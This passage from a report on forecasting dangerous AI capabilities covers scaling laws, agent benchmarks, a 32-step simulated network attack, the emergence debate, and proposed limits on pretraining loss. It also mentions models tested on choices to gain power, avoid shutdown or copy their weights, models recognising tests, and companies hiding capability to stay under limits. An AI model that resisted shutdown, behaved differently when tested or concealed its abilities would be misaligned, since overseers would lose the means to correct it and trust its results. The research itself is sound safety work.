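The accuracy of these forecasts depends on the quality of the benchmarks they start from. In 2023, GPT-4 scored more than 95 per cent on two standard benchmarks, which left almost no room for a better model to show its improvement. If a forecaster kept using such benchmarks, stronger models would look alike and their predicted scores on the test of dangerous capabilities would stop rising, even if their actual scores kept rising. The leaderboard that supplied the data for Kearns and many similar studies stopped accepting models in March 2025 because its benchmarks didn't measure newer abilities in reasoning and agent work.

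Leaked questions usually cause the opposite mistake. A model that has memorised a standard benchmark gets a capability vector that is too high, so its forecast score on the target is also too high, which raises a false alarm. Ruan and colleagues did not correct for leaks. A company could reduce both problems by writing new, harder questions and keeping them secret, but it would also have to run its older models on them to get data for fitting the curve.

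Predicting scores on a target test also requires models that score above zero on it. When Ruan and colleagues moved to harder benchmarks, they had to include larger models in the training set because too few small ones could do any of the tasks. Researchers therefore use other methods to forecast dangerous abilities that no current model shows.

### Forecasting agents from release dates

Pimpale and colleagues tested six ways to predict the best scores that future agents would reach. Each method starts from either training computation or release date, and predicts the benchmark score either directly or through an intermediate measure of general ability. The intermediate measure is either the main component or Elo, a rating based on people's comparisons of pairs of models' answers.

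The study used 38 open models and six benchmarks. It sorted the models into four groups by release date and predicted each group's scores from the earlier groups. The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) for the leading models, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark | From computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
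| Through the main component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best routes started from the release date, perhaps because the date reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. The date is also public, while companies no longer disclose the computation behind most leading models. But a trend over time gives the same forecast for an ordinary training run and for one ten times larger than the trend implies. It also assumes a steady pace, which the seven-fold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 gives reason to doubt.

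For the agent forecasts, they used Elo ratings as an intermediate step, because almost every leading model has one. In February 2025 they predicted January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), Cybench (hacking challenges) and RE-Bench (METR's AI research tasks). They made one forecast for agents with simple software around the model and, where they had the data, another for the best agents anyone had built.

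| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agents, January 2026 | Best guess for a high score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

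The forecast dates for high scores assume the best agents, except on RE-Bench. January 2026 has passed, so anyone can now compare the forecasts with real scores. The result will depend heavily on which agents are included. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple software and 62 per cent with the best public software, a gap more than three times the typical error in their backtests.

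Elo is also only a rough guide to any one skill. Their data include versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o with ratings one point apart, 1284 and 1285. With the same simple software, Claude solved 33 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and GPT-4o solved 21 per cent. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, Claude scored 20 per cent and GPT-4o 12.5 per cent. A forecast of hacking skill based on Elo would have treated the two models as nearly identical.

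### How far ahead the tests reached

Observational scaling laws were tested on models that used far more compute than the models used to fit them. Llama-3-70B, the largest model in the original test set with a published compute figure, used 75 times as much as the upper limit of the main training set. That is nearly three years of progress at the fivefold yearly growth that Bengio and colleagues estimate. But the forecaster had to measure Llama-3-70B on the other benchmarks first, so the method didn't give three years' notice. The check on newer models covered only about four months of releases.

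Pimpale and colleagues did forecast ahead in time, but some of their test periods lasted only two months, and they acknowledged having little evidence about longer ones. Their forecasts for January 2026 reached about 11 months ahead. A company might predict that its next model will score 70 on a test where the capability threshold is 80. If the typical error is 8.2 points, as in their best backtest, and errors follow a normal distribution, the model has about a one in nine chance of crossing the threshold. That is high enough to justify a gate that costs a hundredth of the average loss from a miss. The chance is probably higher for a forecast made a year ahead, since errors tend to grow the further ahead a forecast reaches.

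The dates in their forecasts are too uncertain for scheduling safeguards that take a long time to put in place. The interval for expert-level scores on RE-Bench covered almost eight years and began six months after they published the forecast. A company that needed a year to secure its model weights, and wanted to be ready by the earliest date, would have had to start six months before the forecast came out.

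These intervals came from refitting the curves to random samples of the same data, so they don't cover a change in how developers train models. Nearly all the models behind the forecasts had improved mainly through pretraining. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that such models might make their forecasts too low. Ruan and colleagues had studied step-by-step prompting but not fine-tuning or heavy use of computation while a model answers. A forecaster can refit the curves after several models have used a new training method, but refitting doesn't help predict the first model that uses it.

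## Predicting a dangerous ability that current models lack

Every existing model may score zero on the most worrying tasks, so a forecaster has to predict when models will start to succeed. This is harder than predicting an average score because dangerous abilities often require a long chain of steps, may appear only in a model's rarest outputs, and depend on the tools and effort that people put into using the model. Their danger also comes from their effects in the world, which nobody has measured over time.

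### Why thresholds are harder to forecast than averages

An attack on a company's network takes a series of steps, such as finding a weak machine, stealing a password, and using it to reach other machines. If the attack has 32 steps and a model succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the attack with probability p<sup>32</sup>. The table assumes that an attempt ends at the first failure.

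| Success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 38% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

From the first row to the third, success at each step rises by seven percentage points and the chance of a complete attack rises elevenfold. A forecast of 97 per cent success at each step, give or take two points, would be much more precise than the benchmark forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues tested, but the chance of a complete attack could still be anywhere from 19 to 72 per cent.

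The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the model starts with no credentials and has to get through about 20 machines to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. Its average was only a little over a third higher than that of Opus 4.6, but anyone who counted only complete attacks would have recorded zero for every earlier model.

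A month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI noted that large jumps in ability don't always require a new model release. A forecast tied to release dates would miss such jumps.

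Ten attempts are also too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, and two equally good checkpoints could differ by three or more successes up to one time in four. The Decoder reported 2 complete attacks in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI's figure in May was 3. If a company had set its capability threshold at finishing the attack half the time, it could not tell for certain from these results which of the models had crossed it.

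The steps of a real attack also differ in difficulty. If they were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about two attempts in ten, but Opus 4.6 finished none. That could be bad luck, but models also get stuck at particular points. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. The difference matters to a forecaster because better training in one skill might fix the first problem, while the second would hold the model back in every long attack. According to *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from the AI security company Irregular, models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence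 or recover from their own mistakes.

A forecaster could also predict a model's average score almost perfectly and still be wrong about the danger, because rare successes barely change the average. If a model gives useful help with a dangerous request once in 100 tries, its average score is 1 per cent, but a person who tries 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of getting that help at least once.

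The chance of a successful attack also depends heavily on how people use the model. Suppose a model succeeds at each of the 32 steps 90 per cent of the time, and an attacker adds software that lets it retry each failed step once. If the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, success at each step rises to 99 per cent and the chance of a complete attack rises from 3 to 72 per cent, with no change in the model. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Failed steps did little harm to an attempt in this test because the network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. On a well-defended network, one failed step might end the attack. A forecaster therefore has to predict future attackers' budgets and software and the quality of the defences, as well as the model.

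Outside hacking, the gap between a test and the real danger is even wider. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls an ability dangerous when it weakens an obstacle between a particular person or group and a particular harm. The same model may add little for a novice without a laboratory and a lot for a state that has one. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 per cent of the model group would have. But when 153 people tried the laboratory work itself, help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to how many completed it.

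A forecaster can plot written test scores for dozens of models and extend the trend. Forecasting what novices could do in a laboratory with a model's help would require repeating the same trial on successive generations of models, because a single trial provides only one data point.

### The dispute over emergence

If abilities appear without warning as models grow, extrapolation can't predict them. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that extrapolating from smaller models isn't enough to predict an emergent ability.

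A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their explanation uses the same arithmetic as the 32-step attack. They assumed that the probability of getting one token right rises smoothly with the number of parameters, N:

p = exp(−(N / c)<sup>α</sup>),

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. If an answer has five digits and counts as correct only when every digit is right, accuracy is roughly p<sup>5</sup>. As p rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, accuracy goes from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent. The average number of wrong digits, 5 × (1 − p), falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. The models are the same in both cases, but the first score makes the small one look incapable.

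Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how the ability is measured, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition in the GPT-3 family. The jumps disappeared when they scored how far each answer was from the right one. They also disappeared when they kept all-or-nothing scoring but added many more questions, because even the smaller models were right slightly more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 per cent of the abilities that earlier researchers had called emergent appeared under two scores, both of which give a point only for a fully right answer.

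Several researchers have replied that some jumps survive a change of score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text and tested them on 12 tasks. On four of these, which were examination questions and mathematics problems in English and Chinese, models of every size did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Then they began to improve. (Losses depend on the training text and on how developers divide it into tokens, so this figure is not comparable with OpenAI's.)

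Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions by the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the turning point stayed where it was. The Brier score improved slightly before that point, but this doesn't necessarily support Schaeffer's side, because a model that has learned nothing about the subject can improve its Brier score by spreading its probability evenly over four options instead of putting most of it on a wrong one. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also lists tasks where performance still jumps under the gentler scores, including modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table.

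Others doubt that the abilities are new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes an argument that these abilities combine memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (a model's ability to follow examples in its prompt). If so, a forecaster might do better to measure those components than to wait for the combined ability to appear.

Both sides have good evidence, but for different tasks. In deciding whether to hold back training or release, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because an attack that fails at step 31 does not reach the database. A forecaster who can measure a weak model at every step can still use Schaeffer's result by extrapolating each smooth curve and multiplying the results, although multiplying them magnifies her errors. This doesn't work for a step at which every current model does no better than chance.

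### Forecasting emergence by fine-tuning

A model that fails a task when prompted may succeed after a little training on it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to forecast abilities that their models did not yet show. They measured a model's scale by its pretraining loss and described emergence with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

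score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the model's loss, B the score from guessing, A the slope after the bend, and E the loss at which the ability appears. When they fine-tuned models on examples of the task, the bend moved to weaker models, and more examples moved it further. They described this shift with a second formula,

E(D) = k × (log D)<sup>a</sup> + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, a and C are constants. They estimated all the constants together from many small fine-tuning runs. Then they set D to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt, and read off the loss at which a model would manage the task without any fine-tuning.

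In a hypothetical case, models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples start to succeed at a loss of 2.0, and those fine-tuned on 100 start at 1.9. Each tenfold cut in examples lowers this threshold by 0.1, so with five examples it should be about 1.77. The company's best model has a loss of 1.85 and fails the task when prompted. The forecast is that the ability will appear once a model's loss falls below 1.77.

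Snell and colleagues tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version, which had barely begun to do any of the tasks, and compared the forecasts with the actual losses of the 7-billion and 13-billion versions. They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. They also repeated the test without the later checkpoints to see how far ahead the method worked.

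| Test | Error in the forecast loss | Furthest successful forecast, as a multiple of training computation | True value inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (examination questions) | 0.041 | 4.3 | No |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.022 | 3.9 | Yes |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is acceptable English) | 0.064 | 2.3 | No |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.003 | 1.9 | Yes |

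All four forecasts met the target, which is impressive given that they were based on models with almost no success on the tasks. The uncertainty estimates were less good. Two of the four 90 per cent intervals missed the true value, when only about one in ten should. On MMLU the ability came slightly after the interval, which for a dangerous ability would mean an early alarm. On CoLA it came before the interval, and a gate relying on such a forecast could miss a dangerous ability.

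The method also failed abruptly. On MMLU, leaving out the last two checkpoints gave an error of 0.08, leaving out three gave 0.66, and leaving out four gave 2.3, which is larger than the true loss of 1.81. On CommonsenseQA, the result depended on which examples the researchers randomly drew for fine-tuning. One draw gave an error of 0.035 and the other 1.56, with a 90 per cent interval that lay even further from the truth. Snell and colleagues could recognise these failures because they had larger models to compare with. Someone forecasting an ability that no model has shown would not know whether the method was reliable in that case.

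Forecasting across a fourfold increase in computation also gives little warning. Bengio and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows ten- to thirtyfold a year, so a fourfold increase takes five to seven months, and the 1.9-fold increase covered by the CommonsenseQA forecast takes two to three. Misuse filters might be ready in that time, but the year-long programme to protect model weights would not. Snell and colleagues noted that OpenAI had forecast scores across a thousandfold increase, but only for an ability that its smaller models already had.

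The researchers tried one harder case, a set of programming problems called APPS. Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost none of them, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 per cent. After fine-tuning all three sizes, Snell and colleagues forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90 per cent interval from roughly 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would take a larger model trained on the same data, so the forecast remains untested. The loss at which they expected the ability to appear was only 0.15 below that of the 70-billion model, so an error of 0.1 in predicted loss, which they would count as a success, could put the forecast size off by a factor of two or three.

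None of the five tests measures a dangerous ability. To forecast a model's skill at making a weapon, a developer would need perhaps a few hundred worked examples and would be deliberately training models to do the task. Using a harmless substitute task would avoid this, but the forecast would then be about the substitute. Snell and colleagues also suspected that fine-tuning might work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills. The method would also miss abilities that a model gains from learning to reason at length, because it measures progress by pretraining loss, which that learning doesn't change.

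It predicts when a model will first do better than guessing. For most dangerous abilities, that point is closer to a warning level than to the capability threshold, so a company would still need to estimate how quickly the ability grows afterwards.

### Signs inside the model

Even a perfect understanding of scaling might not predict exactly when a model will gain a dangerous ability. Training starts from random weights, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports experiments in which language models gained abilities abruptly, at moments that depended on those starting weights. Larger models gained the abilities more often and earlier in training. If the largest models behave the same way, a company that trained the same model twice from different starting weights could get a dangerous ability halfway through one run and near the end of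 the other. The best possible forecast before training would then be the probability that the ability appears by a given point.

Researchers may be able to do better during training. In these experiments, each ability appeared together with at least one new attention pattern, which determines which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. When the researchers copied the pattern into an earlier checkpoint, the ability appeared sooner. This is good evidence that the pattern was what the model had been missing, so an engineer who knew which pattern to look for could watch for it.

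Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, turned this idea into a forecast by training 30 small language models with identical settings and studying induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. A model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text and now sees "A" again should predict "B". Induction depends on a simpler component that looks back at the preceding token. The time at which this component formed in each model almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models gained induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is perfect. The best earlier method uses only a model's settings, so it predicts the same time for all 30.

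The typical warning came 975 training steps ahead, or about 15 per cent of the run. In a 90-day run that would be about two weeks, long enough to pause and test the model but too short to build most safeguards.

Howe then tried to make his rule fail. He designed an artificial language in which looking back at the preceding token is useful in itself, and trained models that could not develop the full ability. The component formed anyway, so the simple rule raised a false alarm in all 10 runs. A stricter rule, which required a combination of signs from the known mechanism, raised no false alarms. Monitoring a precursor can therefore mislead, because a model may learn it for some other reason.

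Howe limits his claim to small models and to abilities whose internal precursors researchers already know. Researchers would still have to find the precursors of abilities such as breaking into networks or designing pathogens. These experiments involved no dangerous ability, and a company could not yet base a gate on them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it may widen as models grow.

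### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

The work in this line of research that comes closest to predicting truly dangerous abilities is *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which forecasts what finished models will do after release. A company may test a few thousand requests before it releases a model that will answer billions. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, examined whether the small test could show how bad the worst answers would be.

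Their method starts by measuring each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer when sent that request once. A request that never draws a harmful answer in ordinary tests may still have a probability of one in a million. Jones and colleagues then look only at the ten highest probabilities. If p is the highest probability to expect among n requests, they found that −ln p usually shrinks by about the same proportion each time n grows tenfold, so they can extend the trend to much larger numbers of requests.

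For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1 per cent have elicitation probabilities above one in a million and the top 0.1 per cent are above one in 10,000. Between those points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again at each of the next two tenfold steps, it reaches 6.1 and then 4.1. The worst of 100,000 requests should therefore get a harmful answer about 1.7 per cent of the time, although a developer who sent each of the 1,000 test requests once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

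Jones and colleagues tried this with requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They fitted the trend to between 100 and 1,000 requests and used it to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, and it was too low in 34 per cent of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests instead of only the most dangerous ones, was too low in 72 per cent of cases. The average error of the first method was still about fiftyfold, so some of its forecasts were badly wrong.

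They also gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions and tested it on multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying its weights elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no instructions in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

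Jones and colleagues' forecasts cover dangerous subjects, but they don't predict a dangerous ability. In most of the chemical and biological tests, they measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which is much easier to check than whether the instructions would work for someone in a laboratory. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may also differ from what it does when it is running software. They also assumed that later requests would resemble the test requests, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. AI developers could reduce this last problem by repeating the forecast after release with requests from actual users.

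A company deciding on a release could still use the method to predict that its safeguards will fail at scale before they have failed once. The method is less useful for deciding whether to train the next model. It extrapolates from things the current model already does with some small probability, so it can't predict an ability that the current model lacks altogether.

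## What loss and early checkpoints reveal about the finished model

A company planning a training run can forecast the finished model's loss quite accurately. Predicting a particular ability from that loss is much harder, and post-training then changes the model's abilities.

### Forecasting the loss of a planned run

In the simplest power law, loss keeps falling towards zero as computation grows. But nobody could predict every next word of a text, because a writer often has several good ways to continue. Forecasters therefore usually add a floor:

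L = E + a × C<sup>−b</sup>

As before, L is loss and C is training computation. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Engineers train a series of small models with the same recipe, meaning the same kind of data and the same rules for choosing model size and settings. They estimate E, a and b from the results, then calculate L for the planned run.

Small runs may leave the floor uncertain. Suppose runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation reach losses of 1.00, 0.85 and about 0.75. A curve with a floor of 0.5 fits these results, and a curve with a floor of 0.6 fits them almost as well, to within about 0.01. At 10,000 units, the first curve gives a loss of 0.63 and the second gives 0.67. A company that had promised not to go below a loss of 0.70 would expect to reach that limit at about 450 units if the floor is 0.5 and about 1,130 if it is 0.6.

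The best-known early test of this method is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation to predict GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. The prediction was very close. Before training ended, the company also recorded predictions of how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises that it sorted into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

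OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because small models solve them too rarely for anyone to measure a success rate. These problems most resemble a dangerous ability that current models lack.

On a test called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, so a forecaster who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do poorly. Instead, GPT-4 got almost every question right.

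Marin, a project that trains language models in public, publishes such forecasts before training, which makes them easier to check. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, its forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters was within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss and was based on runs that used 300 times less computation.

Marin published a loss forecast of 2.252 for another large run (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). OpenAI's figures are much lower because it measures loss on different text. The finished Marin model's loss was lower than forecast. For a gate, this error is in the dangerous direction because the model was stronger than its developers had predicted.

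### What checkpoints add

Once a run is under way, the company can compare the actual loss with the forecast every day. But *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea et al., 2025) found that loss improves quickly at first and then slows abruptly. Someone who extended the early part of that run's curve would therefore expect a much better model than the company will get.

Towards the end of a run, engineers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and the loss then drops further. A forecaster who ignored this would make the opposite error and underestimate the finished model.

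Average loss also hides what happens to particular skills. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* tracked the loss on a million unseen tokens across five pretraining runs. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and the jumps were surprisingly consistent between runs. If abilities behaved the same way, a company could use one run to predict roughly when they would jump in the next run of the same design. But in the experiments on attention patterns, the timing depended on the random starting weights, which gives some reason for doubt.

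Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 small models for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* and compared their progress on different kinds of text. The gaps between academic subjects narrowed as the models grew. On tests of risky behaviour, risks connected with capability and influence increased during pretraining, while adversarial risks did not. A company that tracked only average loss would miss both changes. It could track loss separately on, for example, virology papers and computer security code, although low loss on virology papers would not show that a model could help someone make a virus.

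The best reason to watch loss is that, in experiments by Du and colleagues, models with the same loss did about equally well on other tasks, whatever their size. A company could therefore estimate what a checkpoint can do by looking at an older, smaller model that finished at the same loss and whose abilities it already knows. This stops working once the checkpoint's loss falls below that of every earlier model, and it may also fail if the company has changed its training data.

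### OpenAI's proposed limits

Pachocki relies on a similar comparison in OpenAI's November 2026 post. OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code, which it keeps out of training. He describes pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to draw out abilities the model already has.

| Model | Loss | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
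|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Latest models | Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| One recent model | About 0.76 | Solving open mathematics problems one after another |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown |

He prefers loss to benchmarks partly because it stays useful for longer. The benchmarks that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were mostly saturated by the time of GPT-4, and it would make little sense to give GPT-2 most of today's tests.

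Pachocki is especially worried about research on pretraining. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before they suddenly solved a run of them. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up. He also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests.

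Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on how to test such models and challenge the safety arguments for them by the time anyone first uses them. He also proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". No developer would train a model below an agreed loss until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone, such as a successor to the systems that now monitor models' step-by-step reasoning. He set no first limit or date, as the business news site PYMNTS noted.

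An ordinary if-then commitment takes effect when a model has a named ability. Pachocki proposes a limit on loss instead, because he doesn't think anyone can forecast the abilities. Scaling laws predict loss well, so a company could know before a run whether the finished model would cross the limit. Someone still has to choose the limit, and the evidence for any particular value is a short list of past models and the abilities that people noticed in them.

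The recent pace leaves little time to agree on one. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68 in about five or six months, compared with about three years at the 2022 to 2025 rate.

### Doubts about the measure

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of loss as a measure: companies' figures are hard to compare, loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

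Microsoft quickly showed that comparison is possible in at least one case. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, reported a loss of 0.819 for a Microsoft model called MAI-2 Base, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given Microsoft permission to use its evaluation data, and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Most companies have neither advantage. Suleyman suggested that they might use bits per byte, which measures loss per unit of stored text:

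bits per byte = loss / (ln 2 × average bytes per token).

Suppose one company's model has a loss of 0.80 per token and tokens that average 4 bytes, while another's has a loss of 0.72 and tokens that average 3.5 bytes. In bits per byte these losses are 0.289 and 0.297, so the model with the higher loss per token is slightly better at predicting the text. OpenAI's own series may have a related problem, because the company changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

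Measuring loss in bits per byte would not remove the effect of different training data. A model trained on more code will do better on a test made of code, even if it is no better at chemistry. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared publicly known training methods and data from 2019 to 2025. They used benchmarks because they concluded that loss on a fixed dataset couldn't rank models trained on different data. At the small scale they tested, better data had reduced the computation needed to reach a given benchmark score twelvefold, and better models had reduced it 3.7-fold. If the same is true of leading models, much of their progress comes from changes in data, which make losses hardest to compare.

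A common limit would also require companies to share figures they consider commercially sensitive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

PYMNTS reported that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low loss does not prove that a model is accurate. A model that has learned a popular mistake will be good at predicting text that contains it. Raschka (2026), in *Pretraining is (still) not plateauing*, also points out that loss doesn't measure success at tasks, but he finds it fascinating how well it still correlates with the performance people notice in practice.

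The unknown floor matters for setting a series of limits because equal steps in loss can require very unequal increases in computation. In the earlier example with a floor of 0.5, getting from a loss of 0.80 to 0.75 takes about 3.4 times as much computation, while getting from 0.60 to 0.55 takes about 100 times as much. Pachocki warns that, near the floor, small improvements in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

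Others question the recent acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluation set is small. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) accepts the drop in loss but offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and in 2026 it fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power that was already available. If that is right, the recent rate is partly catching up and may not last. gw doesn't claim to know this, but the possibility is a good reason not to schedule safeguards by extending the steep part of the curve.

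Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's analysis, welcomed the figures and called perplexity a natural measure to track and base limits on. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also support a limit, though they think other ways of slowing AI would work better. In their view a slowdown is already urgent, so they are not very worried that nobody knows at what loss a model becomes dangerous.

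Larsen and colleagues are more worried that companies could cheat. A company trying to stay above a loss limit wants its model to look worse than it is. In their extreme example, a very capable model never produces the letter Z, so its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to a token that does occur. A subtler change could be enough to stay above the limit. Training a model with a loss of 0.69 to halve its probability for one correct token in ten would raise its loss to 0.76. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to recover what the company had hidden.

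Larsen and colleagues also worry about an overhang. Under the limit, companies could keep finding better training methods without using them, and AI abilities could jump if someone then lifted or broke the limit, or stole the methods. They would therefore also limit research on pretraining methods. They still think the proposal would help, since even a temporary limit gives people more time.

### Predicting the gains from post-training

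The remaining weakness, progress outside pretraining, is the most serious for a gate. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and can do far more. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have let through nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher.

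Post-training has also made forecasts based on older trends less accurate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested whether steady or accelerating curves better predicted held-out data. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

Such a jump can reach companies at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* reports that on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, Anthropic could have used OpenAI's experience to foresee its own jump. But the main cause may instead be AI helping with the research, as METR concluded, and a jump with that cause would be harder to predict from another company's history.

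A company can try to forecast its own gains from the early part of a reinforcement-learning run. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this with an S-shaped curve:

R = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub> / C)<sup>B</sup>)

R is the score after C units of reinforcement learning, R<sub>0</sub> is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C<sub>mid</sub> is the computation needed for half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. They preferred this curve to a power law, which researchers usually fit only above some minimum amount of computation. A reinforcement-learning run gives few measurements, about 75 in one of their main fits, so they needed to keep the early ones. After experiments totaling more than 400,000 hours of chip time, they successfully predicted the results of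 a run of up to 100,000 hours.

The forecast is much less reliable if the company has seen only the beginning of the curve. Suppose B is 1 and two models start at 20 per cent. One has a ceiling of 60 per cent and makes half its gain after 10 units of computation. The other has a ceiling of 100 per cent and makes half its gain after 21 units. The table shows their scores.

| Reinforcement learning | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 100% |
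|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 24% | 24% |
| 2 units | 27% | 27% |
| 100 units | 56% | 86% |

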